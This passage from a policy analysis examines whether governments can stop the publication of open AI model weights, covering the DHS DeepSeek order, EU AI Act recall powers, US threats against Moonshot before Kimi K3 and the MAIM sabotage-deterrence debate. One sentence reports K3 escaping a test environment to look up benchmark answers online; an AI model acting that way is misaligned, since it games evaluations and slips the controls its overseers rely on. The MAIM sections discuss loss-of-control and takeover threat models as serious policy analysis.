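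DHS's main concern was that prompts typed into DeepSeek's service could reach Chinese intelligence, a risk that does not arise when an agency runs a copy on its own hardware. DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other flaws, which could affect any copy. It did not accuse DeepSeek of endangering the public by publishing weights.

The order was also less effective as a deterrent because almost nobody outside government knew about it for three months, and a developer cannot take account of a penalty it has not heard of. If the 60-day period for requesting exceptions began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before DHS published the order.

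Keeping weights private does not protect a company from this law either. The Pentagon removed Anthropic, which does not publish its models' weights, from its supply chain. A federal appeals court upheld the removal by reading this law broadly, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

### Finding models built on other models

An agency can easily delete DeepSeek's app, but it may not know which of its third-party products rely on DeepSeek's weights. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls tracking these products a major challenge.

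In March 2026 the American company Cursor launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A user noticed a revealing model name in the software's traffic, and Cursor then confirmed the origin. If Cursor had changed the name, outsiders would have had much less evidence of where the model came from.

An inspector who has a model's weights file can compare it with the original, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. But vendors of hosted software do not normally hand over the file. Comparison also fails for a distilled model, which may have learned from DeepSeek's answers without containing any of its weights. The government must therefore rely largely on vendors' declarations, and a vendor may not know the full history of a model it downloaded.

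Congress has considered a wider ban with a clearer definition. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027, which would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai). It would also cover "derivative models", meaning those substantially derived from a listed company's models by fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or merging. Another bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would apply a similar rule across the federal government, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Both bills were still proposals in mid-October.

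The word "substantially" would be hard to apply. Suppose a vendor trains a model on a million examples, of which 20,000 came from DeepSeek. Officials would have to decide whether 2% counts as substantial, and the vendor might not know the figure, since people post AI-written answers all over the web. A strict reading could cover many American models, while a loose one would let a vendor disguise a Chinese model with moderate retraining.

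American purchasing rules can even favour developers that publish more. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main buying agency, adopted a clause for AI contracts from 19 October. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause distinguishes open-weight models from fully open ones, whose developers also publish the training code and data. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors need not pass the clause's requirements on foreign control down to fully open models, but open-weight models get no such exception. This makes some sense if the worry is hidden flaws, because outsiders can inspect a fully open model more thoroughly, but it rewards the wrong behaviour if the aim is to prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities.

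### The European power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a power much closer to release control. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which cover models such as Kimi and GLM. It can demand documents, test a model, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have ordered any model off the market. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

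A provider that breaks the rules or disobeys such an order faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a laboratory with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15% of its annual turnover. At one dollar to the euro, a €15 million fine would deter the company in the earlier example, which gained $10 million by publishing, if it thought the chance of paying was above two thirds.

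The Act's exemption for open-source models does little for frontier developers. It removes some documentation duties, but developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. It does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that leading models exceed. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also deny the exemption to models whose licences restrict use by the size of the user's business, so K3 would probably not qualify anyway, because its licence has a revenue threshold.

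The Act also gives the Commission some warning. A provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can happen during training. The Commission could then open discussions with the provider before the weights are public. If the provider cooperates, this would be more useful than a recall order, because developers cannot recall files that other people have already downloaded.

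The EU's rules have three gaps. First, a laboratory without European offices or assets can ignore a fine, much as DeepSeek dismissed the Italian regulator. Second, a developer can decline the European market and publish anyway. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models, for example, excludes users in the EU, Britain and South Korea, but the files are on the open internet. Under the Commission's guidelines, a European company that builds such a model into its product takes on the provider's duties. Third, the guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less.

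### What exclusion costs the releaser

Developers that give away their weights earn money mainly by running models for customers. They sell access through an API, charge for apps and coding tools, or install and adapt models on a customer's own machines. Such installations brought in about 85% of Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2025, according to its share prospectus. Developers can also charge large hosts licence fees, as Moonshot does for K3. A reputation for good open models also attracts customers and staff.

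Developers differ widely in how much they depend on foreign sales. Z.ai earned most of its revenue in China in early 2025, while MiniMax, a Chinese rival, earned more than 70% of its revenue abroad in the first nine months of that year. Losing foreign markets would have hurt MiniMax far more than Z.ai.

The scope of the exclusion matters just as much. Suppose a laboratory would lose $0.5 million a year if US government agencies stopped buying from it, $10 million if the whole US market closed, and $30 million if Europe and other American allies closed their markets too. If it gains $10 million by publishing, the threat of losing government sales cannot deter it, and even the certain loss of the US market would only cancel the gain. The threat of losing all these markets would deter it if it thought the chance of that happening was more than one in three.

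DeepSeek probably lost almost nothing directly from the DHS order. Several federal bodies, including the Commerce Department, had already restricted its products, according to Farrell (2026), *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*. The indirect effect could be larger. Zhou expects American companies that serve the government or regulated industries to rely less on Chinese models, because keeping a separate version of a product for federal customers is expensive.

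But this caution would mostly hurt the American companies. DeepSeek's licence for R1 requires no payment, so if a vendor running R1 on its own servers switches to another model, DeepSeek loses no revenue, only some reputation and influence. Moonshot would lose fees as well if a large host stopped using K3.

Few figures exist on use after the bans. The most relevant come from a study by OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, of its traffic in the year to November 2025. Chinese open models' share of weekly traffic was as low as 1.2% in late 2024, averaged about 13% over the year and approached 30% in some weeks. The bans of early 2025 did not stop this growth. However, OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, whom the bans did not cover, and nobody can tell how fast use would have grown without the bans.

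Blocking a laboratory's hosted service could even make publishing its weights more attractive, as could the loss of chips abroad, because local companies can run the published weights. The laboratory would earn less from published weights than from selling access, but it would keep its influence and perhaps collect licence fees.

### What exclusion costs the enforcer

A ban on government use is credible because it places little burden on the enforcer. Agencies can choose other suppliers, and the government needs no new power over private citizens. The ban still causes some diplomatic friction. On 21 October China's commerce ministry condemned the DHS order and promised "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

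A government does much more harm if it bars private companies from using the weights. The clearest example is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July 2026 intrusion, when closed models' safeguards could not distinguish the company's requests from an attacker's. Uren explains that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help identify which passwords and keys the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys, without sending any of this sensitive material to another company.

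Neither blocking Z.ai's app nor banning government use would have affected this work. A ban on possession would have forced Hugging Face to find another tool during an attack. A ban on products built on GLM might also have stopped a security company from selling the same analysis to a federal agency.

The example is a stronger argument for exempting defenders than for leaving all open weights unrestricted. The China FIREWALL Act already has an exception for security research. Closed developers can also reduce the problem by giving trusted defenders less restricted models, which Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do for leading security firms, according to Uren's newsletter. These programmes help only defenders who joined before an attack, and those defenders may still have to send sensitive data to another company.

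American businesses are divided over exclusion. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that objected when GSA's draft clause threatened to keep open-source AI out of federal purchases (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, August 2026). Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Nvidia has an interest in the outcome because it sells chips to people who run open models. Uren cites a source close to the administration who said that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. They too would profit from the policy they favor. This dispute gives foreign developers reason to doubt that Washington will close the whole market.

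Better American open models would make it easier to exclude Chinese ones. Reflection AI, an American start-up in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October, and Amazon's Ergo followed in December. If these models can replace Chinese ones, American companies will have less reason to oppose a ban. That would help a government worried about dependence on China, but each strong American release adds to the problem for a government that wants to keep dangerous capabilities out of public hands.

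## What happened when Washington threatened Moonshot before the Kimi K3 release?

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, the day it had promised and five days after American officials raised the possibility of sanctions. No government appears to have threatened a developer so soon before a scheduled release of frontier weights. The officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models and using banned chips, but not of planning to publish something dangerous. A vague threat over how Moonshot made the model therefore did not stop the release, but this is weak evidence of how the company would have responded to a clear threat to punish publication, which no official made in public.

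### Eleven days in July

Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and promised to release the weights on 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for building web pages in blind tests run by Arena, a firm that has users compare models' answers. In Arena's broader ranking of text answers, K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

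On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot on X of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American rules bar from sale to Chinese firms, and of using GB300s in Thailand, probably for training (ChinaTechNews.com, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). He also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and switching between access methods to avoid detection. Treasury Secretary Bessent added his warning about sanctions and Entity List designations. Uren read the statements as a coordinated signal and wrote that the administration "seems certain" to list some Chinese companies.

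Moonshot released the Kimi K3 weights on schedule. It also published a technical report and some of the software it uses to run AI systems, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) describes.

### What the officials objected to

Kratsios accepted ordinary distillation as legitimate and condemned only covert distillation. Officials also endorsed open-weight models in general, as the administration's AI Action Plan had a year earlier. Neither man is known to have asked Moonshot to keep its weights private.

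Keeping the weights private would not have answered either accusation, so Moonshot had little assurance that holding back would spare it. Suppose Moonshot gained 10 by publishing, would lose 30 if it were listed, and saw a 40% chance of being listed even if it kept the weights private. If publishing raised that chance to 50%, the extra expected loss was only 3. The threat would have deterred the release only if publishing raised the chance above 73%.

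Moonshot may have suspected that its plan to publish K3 had more to do with the threats than officials admitted. The officials' statements came days before the release, and Anthropic (2026) mentioned reports that some officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. But publishing might have protected Moonshot, since every American company that adopted K3 would have a reason to oppose such a ban.

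The accusations were also open to dispute. If Moonshot had only rented chips in Thailand, it may not have broken any rule, because the Commerce Department treated rented computing power as outside export controls until November. Buying the servers would have been a clearer breach. Uren cites Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance. Moonshot also had little time to copy Fable 5. Anthropic released that model in June but, after the Commerce Department's order, fully restored it only about two weeks before K3's launch. However, automated accounts can collect many answers in two weeks, and Moonshot could have distilled older models for longer.

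### Opposition in America and China

American companies began to organise against restrictions before Moonshot released Kimi K3. On 24 July, 25 of them, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X, according to Fortune (2026). By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

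The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights after release, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find faults in models they can inspect. They also described distillation as a widely used technique and asked for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying, which could include penalties against Moonshot if it used fraud. The letter mainly argued against banning open models, and many signatories sell chips, hosting or products that depend on them. OpenAI and Google signed later, which is more surprising because both earn money from closed models, though both also publish smaller open ones.

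Nearly 200 start-ups sent the administration a separate appeal not to cut off Chinese open-weight models. They warned that a ban would put hundreds of young companies out of business and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

Anthropic did not sign the industry letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on the day of K3's release that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wanted tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models before release. He also disputed the signatories' claim that wide access helps defenders. He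 feared that in biology a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, but a defence would take years to build.

Mandatory testing comes closest to a control on release, since a government could forbid developers to publish a model that failed. Amodei accepted that the tests would have to be global and that China would have to agree to them. He thought limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons was possible because it would also serve China's interests.

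Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, was more worried about American companies' dependence on Chinese models. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 29 July, Cotton (2026) asked for strict chip controls, a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models and support for American open models. He did not ask for penalties against Moonshot for publishing K3, and his request for more American open models suggests that he did not oppose open release in general.

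China's commerce ministry responded on 27 July, calling the American approach "AI hegemony" and promising "all necessary measures" if Washington substantially harmed Chinese interests, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The ministry said that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, and that Chinese models had come out around the same time as leading American ones. It also cited the start-ups' appeal. The same day, it objected to a new 12.5% tariff Washington had imposed on Chinese goods, so a dispute over one laboratory could easily have become part of a larger trade conflict.

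### What Washington did next

As of early December 2026, the United States does not appear to have sanctioned Moonshot or put it on the Entity List. Zhou found in mid-October that Washington had listed no Chinese open-weight developer over distillation since the summer's accusations. Moonshot was not among the five entities sanctioned in October over stolen Google secrets or the seven companies that Commerce listed in November.

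American laboratories' own defences may have made official action seem less urgent. According to Zhou, Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract Claude's reasoning, and added a system to detect bulk copying. It also began to charge for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. Anthropic reported that these measures had cut extractable reasoning by 90% to 99%. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, suggested that such defences could reduce the need for immediate government intervention.

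Bessent had said only that penalties were possible, so he did not break a promise. But more than four months after the public warning, Washington has not penalized the company that provoked it, which gives other developers reason to think the next warning is less likely to lead to a penalty.

### Why the threat did not stop the release

The simplest explanation is that the officials did not threaten the release. That explanation is sufficient, but it would be wrong if someone in Washington had privately offered to spare Moonshot if it kept K3 closed. No such offer is known, but records of Moonshot's contacts with American officials that week could show whether one was made.

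The wording was also vague. "On the table" did not commit the Treasury to any action, and Moonshot could not tell from it how to avoid a penalty. If vagueness was the main problem, a warning that specified the forbidden act, the penalty and the deadline should have more effect on a similar company.

The threat also came late, six days after Moonshot had publicly promised a date. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October, three months after the threat and four days after the sanctions over Google's secrets, and again promised the weights. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that it published them. Lateness cannot explain the K3.1 Pro release, because Moonshot had months to reconsider before committing to a date.

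Moonshot also had reason to doubt that Washington would act. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency committee had approved more than 100 companies, including DeepSeek, for the Entity List the previous year. The administration had held off on listing them because it feared worse relations with Beijing. A new threat was hard to believe when officials had not acted on a decision they had already made, although Uren, an informed observer, was confident that listings were coming.

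Moonshot's preparations would show whether it believed the threat. A company that expected a listing would probably stockpile chips, find other cloud providers and warn its investors. If Moonshot did these things and published anyway, it took the threat seriously but thought that withholding K3 would not help, or would not help enough to justify it. If it did nothing, it probably thought the threat was a bluff.

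Finally, Moonshot may have gained too much from publishing to give it up. Publishing would have let it keep its promise, strengthen its reputation and earn licence fees from large hosts. But Willison found that most of the hosts offering K3 on release day charged the same price as Moonshot, so publishing also created direct competitors. Outsiders cannot calculate whether the benefits outweighed the losses without the company's accounts. Z.ai had kept publishing for 18 months while on the Entity List, which suggested that Moonshot could survive a listing too.

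The first explanation and doubts about enforcement fit both releases best, but the two releases cannot show which mattered more. A threat would distinguish them if officials explicitly tied it to publication and made it before the developer announced a release date. If the developer still published, it must have doubted the threat or valued the release more than it feared the penalty.

### Did later pressure slow Moonshot down?

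One can also argue that Washington failed to stop K3 but has since made its successors harder to build. After the November rule on rented chips, Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At late November's rental price, that sum would rent about 2,400 B300s for a year, which is well below Barnett's range for a frontier training run but a substantial loss for further training or for serving customers. The abandoned deal is also firmer evidence than the forecasts of delay, because Moonshot has already given up access to the chips.

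The releases so far do not show a slowdown. K3.1 Pro's weights came out 100 days after K3's, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the newer model as K3 with much more training, so its timing does not show how quickly the company can build an entirely new model. If Moonshot keeps to its usual six months between major releases, K3's successor should appear around January 2027. A release that summer would fit the company's warning that the gap could double, though technical problems could cause the same delay.

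Even a clear delay would show only that the United States can deny Moonshot some of what it needs, not that the July threat had made the company less willing to publish.

Moonshot did show one sign of restraint with K3.1 Pro. It said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data so that the model would not extend what freely available models could do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's own results on a test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%, so K3.1 Pro would have outscored it without the cuts. But K3 had solved only 33.3%, so Moonshot still released a model that was much better at hacking than its last one.

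American pressure may have contributed to the cuts, but other reasons are plausible. K3 had attracted scrutiny in August after escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, and in October Beijing proposed its own export controls on AI cyber technology. Whatever the reason, Moonshot was willing to weaken a model before releasing it but not to withhold it. Governments may therefore find it easier to persuade developers to remove a dangerous ability than to keep a model private, although anyone with suitable data and enough chips could try to train the ability back in.

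## Could the threat of sabotage prevent a release?

A government could threaten to sabotage an AI project before it produces any weights to publish. The best-known proposal of this kind is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), but it is meant to stop one country from dominating the rest through AI. Sabotage might delay a model that is still in training. Once the model is finished, a saboteur would have to destroy every copy, because the developer could publish the weights from any copy that survived.

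### What MAIM would deter

Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country with sole control of it could overpower its rivals, and that a country that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Either danger would give rivals a reason to sabotage a project to build it before the project succeeded, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to try for dominance. This is mostly deterrence by denial, because the threat is to make the project fail.

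The clearest trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. A country that achieved this might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because sabotage is relatively easy. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that security at most laboratories is lax, that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile, and that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. These are good reasons to think governments could attack AI projects, but deterrence also requires their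 rivals to expect such attacks.

Governments would follow an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and covert sabotage, then moves to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Starting with the least severe responses gives the target a chance to stop.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this arrangement needs support to remain stable. It recommends that rivals discuss which projects would provoke an attack and what each step on the escalation ladder means, so that neither side mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. It also recommends building data centres far from cities, to spare civilians if an attack came, and advises against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Inspections and other verification would help each side distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary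 customers.

### How a release differs from a bid for dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues deal with open weights under nonproliferation, a separate part of their strategy. It is meant to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors by controlling chips, securing weights and putting safeguards on models. An appendix lists three critical capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. The first two are the usual reasons to stop a release, and the third is closest to the danger MAIM addresses.

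Publishing weights is in one respect the opposite of a bid for dominance, because a country seeking dominance has to keep its best model to itself, while an open release gives it to everyone, including rivals. One defender of MAIM, commenting on a critical essay, wrote that the gap between countries' capabilities provokes sabotage, and that stealing weights is arguably a form of sabotage too because it narrows the gap. A release narrows the gap without theft. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models, and a release would give Russia such a model.

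A government would therefore need a motive other than fear of being dominated to sabotage a release. It might fear that criminals and terrorists would use the model, or that a model capable of AI research would let many groups start a recursion they could not control. MAIM's reasoning would partly apply to the second fear, because a loss of control anywhere could threaten every country.

The threat would also be less mutual. China's laboratories publish the strongest open weights, so the United States would have more releases to stop than China would. But the United States has far more computing power, so it would have more to lose if each side began attacking the other's data centres. If the American government sabotaged Moonshot to protect hospitals from hackers, it could provoke attacks on much more valuable American projects.

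### Training, storage and publication

A saboteur could try to disrupt a release while the developer is training the model, storing the finished weights, or publishing them.

Training gives a government the most warning of a release, possibly months. But the government may not know whether the developer will publish the model, since training looks the same either way. Moonshot's record makes publication a reasonable guess, but a laboratory that publishes only some of its models is harder to predict. If it published one model in four, a government that sabotaged every training run would, on average, attack three models that would have stayed private for each release it delayed.

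Outsiders may not be able to tell when training ends. A developer that first sells access to the model, as Moonshot did with K3 and K3.1 Pro, reveals that it exists and lets other governments test it, but by then the weights are in storage. Suppose a developer holds ten copies and a saboteur has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is about 60%. It would fall to 8% with 50 copies, and to zero if one copy were on a disconnected drive that the saboteur could not reach.

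Publication leaves a saboteur less time than any other stage, because hosts start copying the file at once. Disrupting the upload would mean interfering with repositories that many other people use, such as the one run by Hugging Face, an American company. Even if this worked, the developer could try again later or use another site.

### Can sabotage do more than delay?

David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI essay on refining MAIM, doubts that sabotage can stop even a training run. Developers track a model's performance closely, so they would probably notice interference before training ended and could return to an earlier saved version. An attack that ruined the last three weeks of a four-month run would set the developer back about three weeks, plus the time it took to find the problem. Attacks on hardware would have to reach machines of different designs held by different organisations,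 and operators could switch machines off once they noticed. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have.

Abecassis also draws on tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and laboratories in an imagined AI race. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, which slowed both sides, but he had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even air strikes halt development. He admits the sample is small. The outcomes also depend partly on what the organisers and players think sabotage can do.

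Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A country that expects sabotage must divert money from research to protection. It may also choose safer methods if rivals reserve their worst threats for a recursion. If it ignores milder attacks and refuses to negotiate, it reveals its intentions, which helps its rivals justify stronger measures.

This reply is more convincing for a race than for a release, because delaying the leader in a race helps its rivals catch up. Delaying a release helps only if defenders use the time, and only until another laboratory publishes a similar model. If sabotage delayed Moonshot by six months but Z.ai published an equally capable model after two, defenders would gain two months. Developers can also build on models they already have, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.4, so a saboteur could not assume that stopping one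 large training run would stop the next release.

Another common objection to MAIM is weaker when the aim is to stop a release. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the think tank RAND argued in 2025 that a country which gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. A developer asked only to keep its weights private loses less, because it can keep the model and sell access to it.

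Suppose a developer's whole programme is worth 100 to it and publishing one model would add 10. If a government demands that the developer abandon the programme, the developer loses 100 for certain if it obeys, but if it defies the demand it loses 100 only if the sabotage succeeds. If the government demands only that it not publish, the developer gives up 10 by obeying, and the threat should deter it if it sees more than a 10% chance of losing the programme. This assumes that sabotage could destroy the whole programme. If the developer could restore its saved copies and lose only 5, even certain sabotage would not deter it. The developer would also need some assurance that the government would leave its programme alone if it complied.

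Sabotaging a developer's next project after a release would be a punishment. If the sabotage is covert, *k*, the cost of punishing, is probably lower than with sanctions, because a secret attack disrupts no trade and is less likely to bring retaliation. But *r*, the reputation gained by punishing, is also lower, because other developers cannot learn from an attack they never hear about. Even the victim may blame a failed training run on its own mistakes. An enforcer that wanted others to take notice would have to let them know who was responsible and why, which would bring back much of the risk of retaliation.

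### Where would the red line be?

A threat also needs a red line, an act that the target knows will bring a response. Abecassis argues that MAIM's suggested line, the start of an intelligence recursion, comes too late, because a recursion might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. Earlier lines are hard to draw. AI improves in many areas at once, so a model built for ordinary programming may also be better at AI research, and its developer can make it more capable after the main training ends. A country could also advance in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing.

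Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the power grid. Laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. Rivals can use talks to clarify what they mean, and if talks fail, they can use a limited attack to show that the other side has crossed a line.

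The lack of attacks on the power grid is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons not to attack it. But the general point is sound, since people often avoid an act when they are unsure how badly others will react.

Publication is a much clearer act than the start of a recursion, because anyone can see whether the weights are available. The difficulty is deciding which models the threat covers. Salami slicing is possible here too, if each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Progress can also come in large steps, as when K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 on Moonshot's hacking test. A government with a limit between the two scores would have had to test K3.1 Pro, or trust Moonshot's figures, before the weights came out.

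A vague threat is also riskier when the aim is to prevent a release. In a long race, a government can use a limited attack to correct a misunderstanding of its threat before the project is finished. A developer that misunderstands a threat against publication may discover its mistake only after the weights are public. Vague warnings did not stop Moonshot from publishing K3, though those warnings concerned distillation and chips.

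### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power can attack the other without being destroyed in return. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that they think make nuclear deterrence work and argue that AI meets them poorly or uncertainly. The last column of the table applies the same conditions to a release.

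| Condition for nuclear deterrence | A rival's AI project | A release of weights |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | No single event is comparable to a launch | The upload is clear, but which models count is not |
| Visible in time to respond | Developers may hide it | Often visible only after it has happened |
| Clear attribution | AI attacks may be hard to trace | Clear if a company publishes openly, unclear after a leak |
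| The ability to respond survives | Uncertain | Usually yes, since publication does not disarm anyone |
| The response is very likely to work | Uncertain | It cannot recover published weights |
| Weapons stay under their owner's control | An AI system might escape | The publisher gives up control deliberately |
| Both sides understand the threat | Not yet | The enforcer would have to explain it in advance |

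Hendrycks and Khoja object that comparing MAIM to MAD judges it by the wrong standard. MAD depends on retaliating after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on stopping a project before it succeeds. So under MAIM, a country does not need to survive a first strike or prove who attacked it, and the target can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. They instead compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

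That answers some of the seven points, but it makes success and early warning more important. A country that relies on retaliation can wait until it sees the attack, while one that relies on prevention has to judge an unfinished project correctly. To prevent a release, the enforcer must also correctly predict what the developer will do with the model.

Wildeford and Delaney also object that a country can deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. In 2018 the American government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to consider that before attacking an American AI project, and the United States would have a similar worry about attacking a Chinese one. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could reject MAIM by protecting its projects and promising massive retaliation against anyone who attacked them, though they admit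 this would be risky too.

They also point out that most governments regard training AI as legitimate and missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as national security officials come to understand the stakes, and describe sabotage of a bid for total power as a form of self-defence. Attitudes are less likely to change in favour of sabotaging a publisher of open models. The US and Chinese governments have officially encouraged such models, and many countries benefit from them. A government that attacked a laboratory for publishing one would have to persuade its allies that this model was different.

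### What rivals can observe

An enforcer must first find the project. Jason Ross Arnold describes four difficulties in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025):

1. Governments may watch the wrong things. Chips, computing power and data centres are relatively easy to count, but new algorithms or more efficient use of data can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly for this reason.
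2. A breakthrough may come faster than a government can detect it and respond.
3. Many laboratories work at many sites, which spreads intelligence agencies thin.
4. Spying can cause a crisis, and a spy sent to monitor a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

A government might sabotage a harmless project, for example by mistaking a national cloud service for an attempt to reach superintelligence first, or it might miss a dangerous one. Arnold fears that when the harm from missing a dangerous project seems unlimited, each side will want to attack first.

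Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of war, but attribute this to the race rather than to MAIM. They argue that governments would spy on one another and might attack in panic even without MAIM, and hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections and devices that verify where chips are. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat is supposed to let a government see a rival's project, but the government must already see the project to threaten it credibly. An enforcer could instead demand inspections by threatening something it can already see, but that would be closer to ordinary blackmail and more likely to escalate.

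Verification methods also take time to develop. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in, but most technical methods need years of research. Developers could split a training run among many sites, perhaps with about 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres.

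Some of this is easier for a release. Outsiders can learn a good deal about Chinese laboratories' methods and abilities from their earlier open models, as Arnold acknowledges. Governments can also test a new model before its weights come out if the company offers a hosted version first. But counting chips cannot reveal a plan to publish, which only a few executives may know about until the company announces it. An agreement against release would need some way to verify that finished weights stayed where they were. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and monitoring the data centre closely, but their aim is to check how people use a deployed model.

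Under MAIM, rivals would have to leave their projects open enough for foreign agencies to inspect and disrupt, but secure enough to stop thieves and disgruntled employees from leaking the weights. These requirements conflict because a weakness that lets a saboteur damage a model may also let someone copy it. An enforcer that kept laboratories vulnerable to prevent deliberate releases could therefore make leaks more likely.

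### Would a government take the risk?

More recent work casts further doubt on whether governments would carry out such threats. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless activity. They are also unsure that cyberattacks could eliminate an AI programme. But they think a government might risk nuclear war to avoid falling decisively behind, especially if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly.

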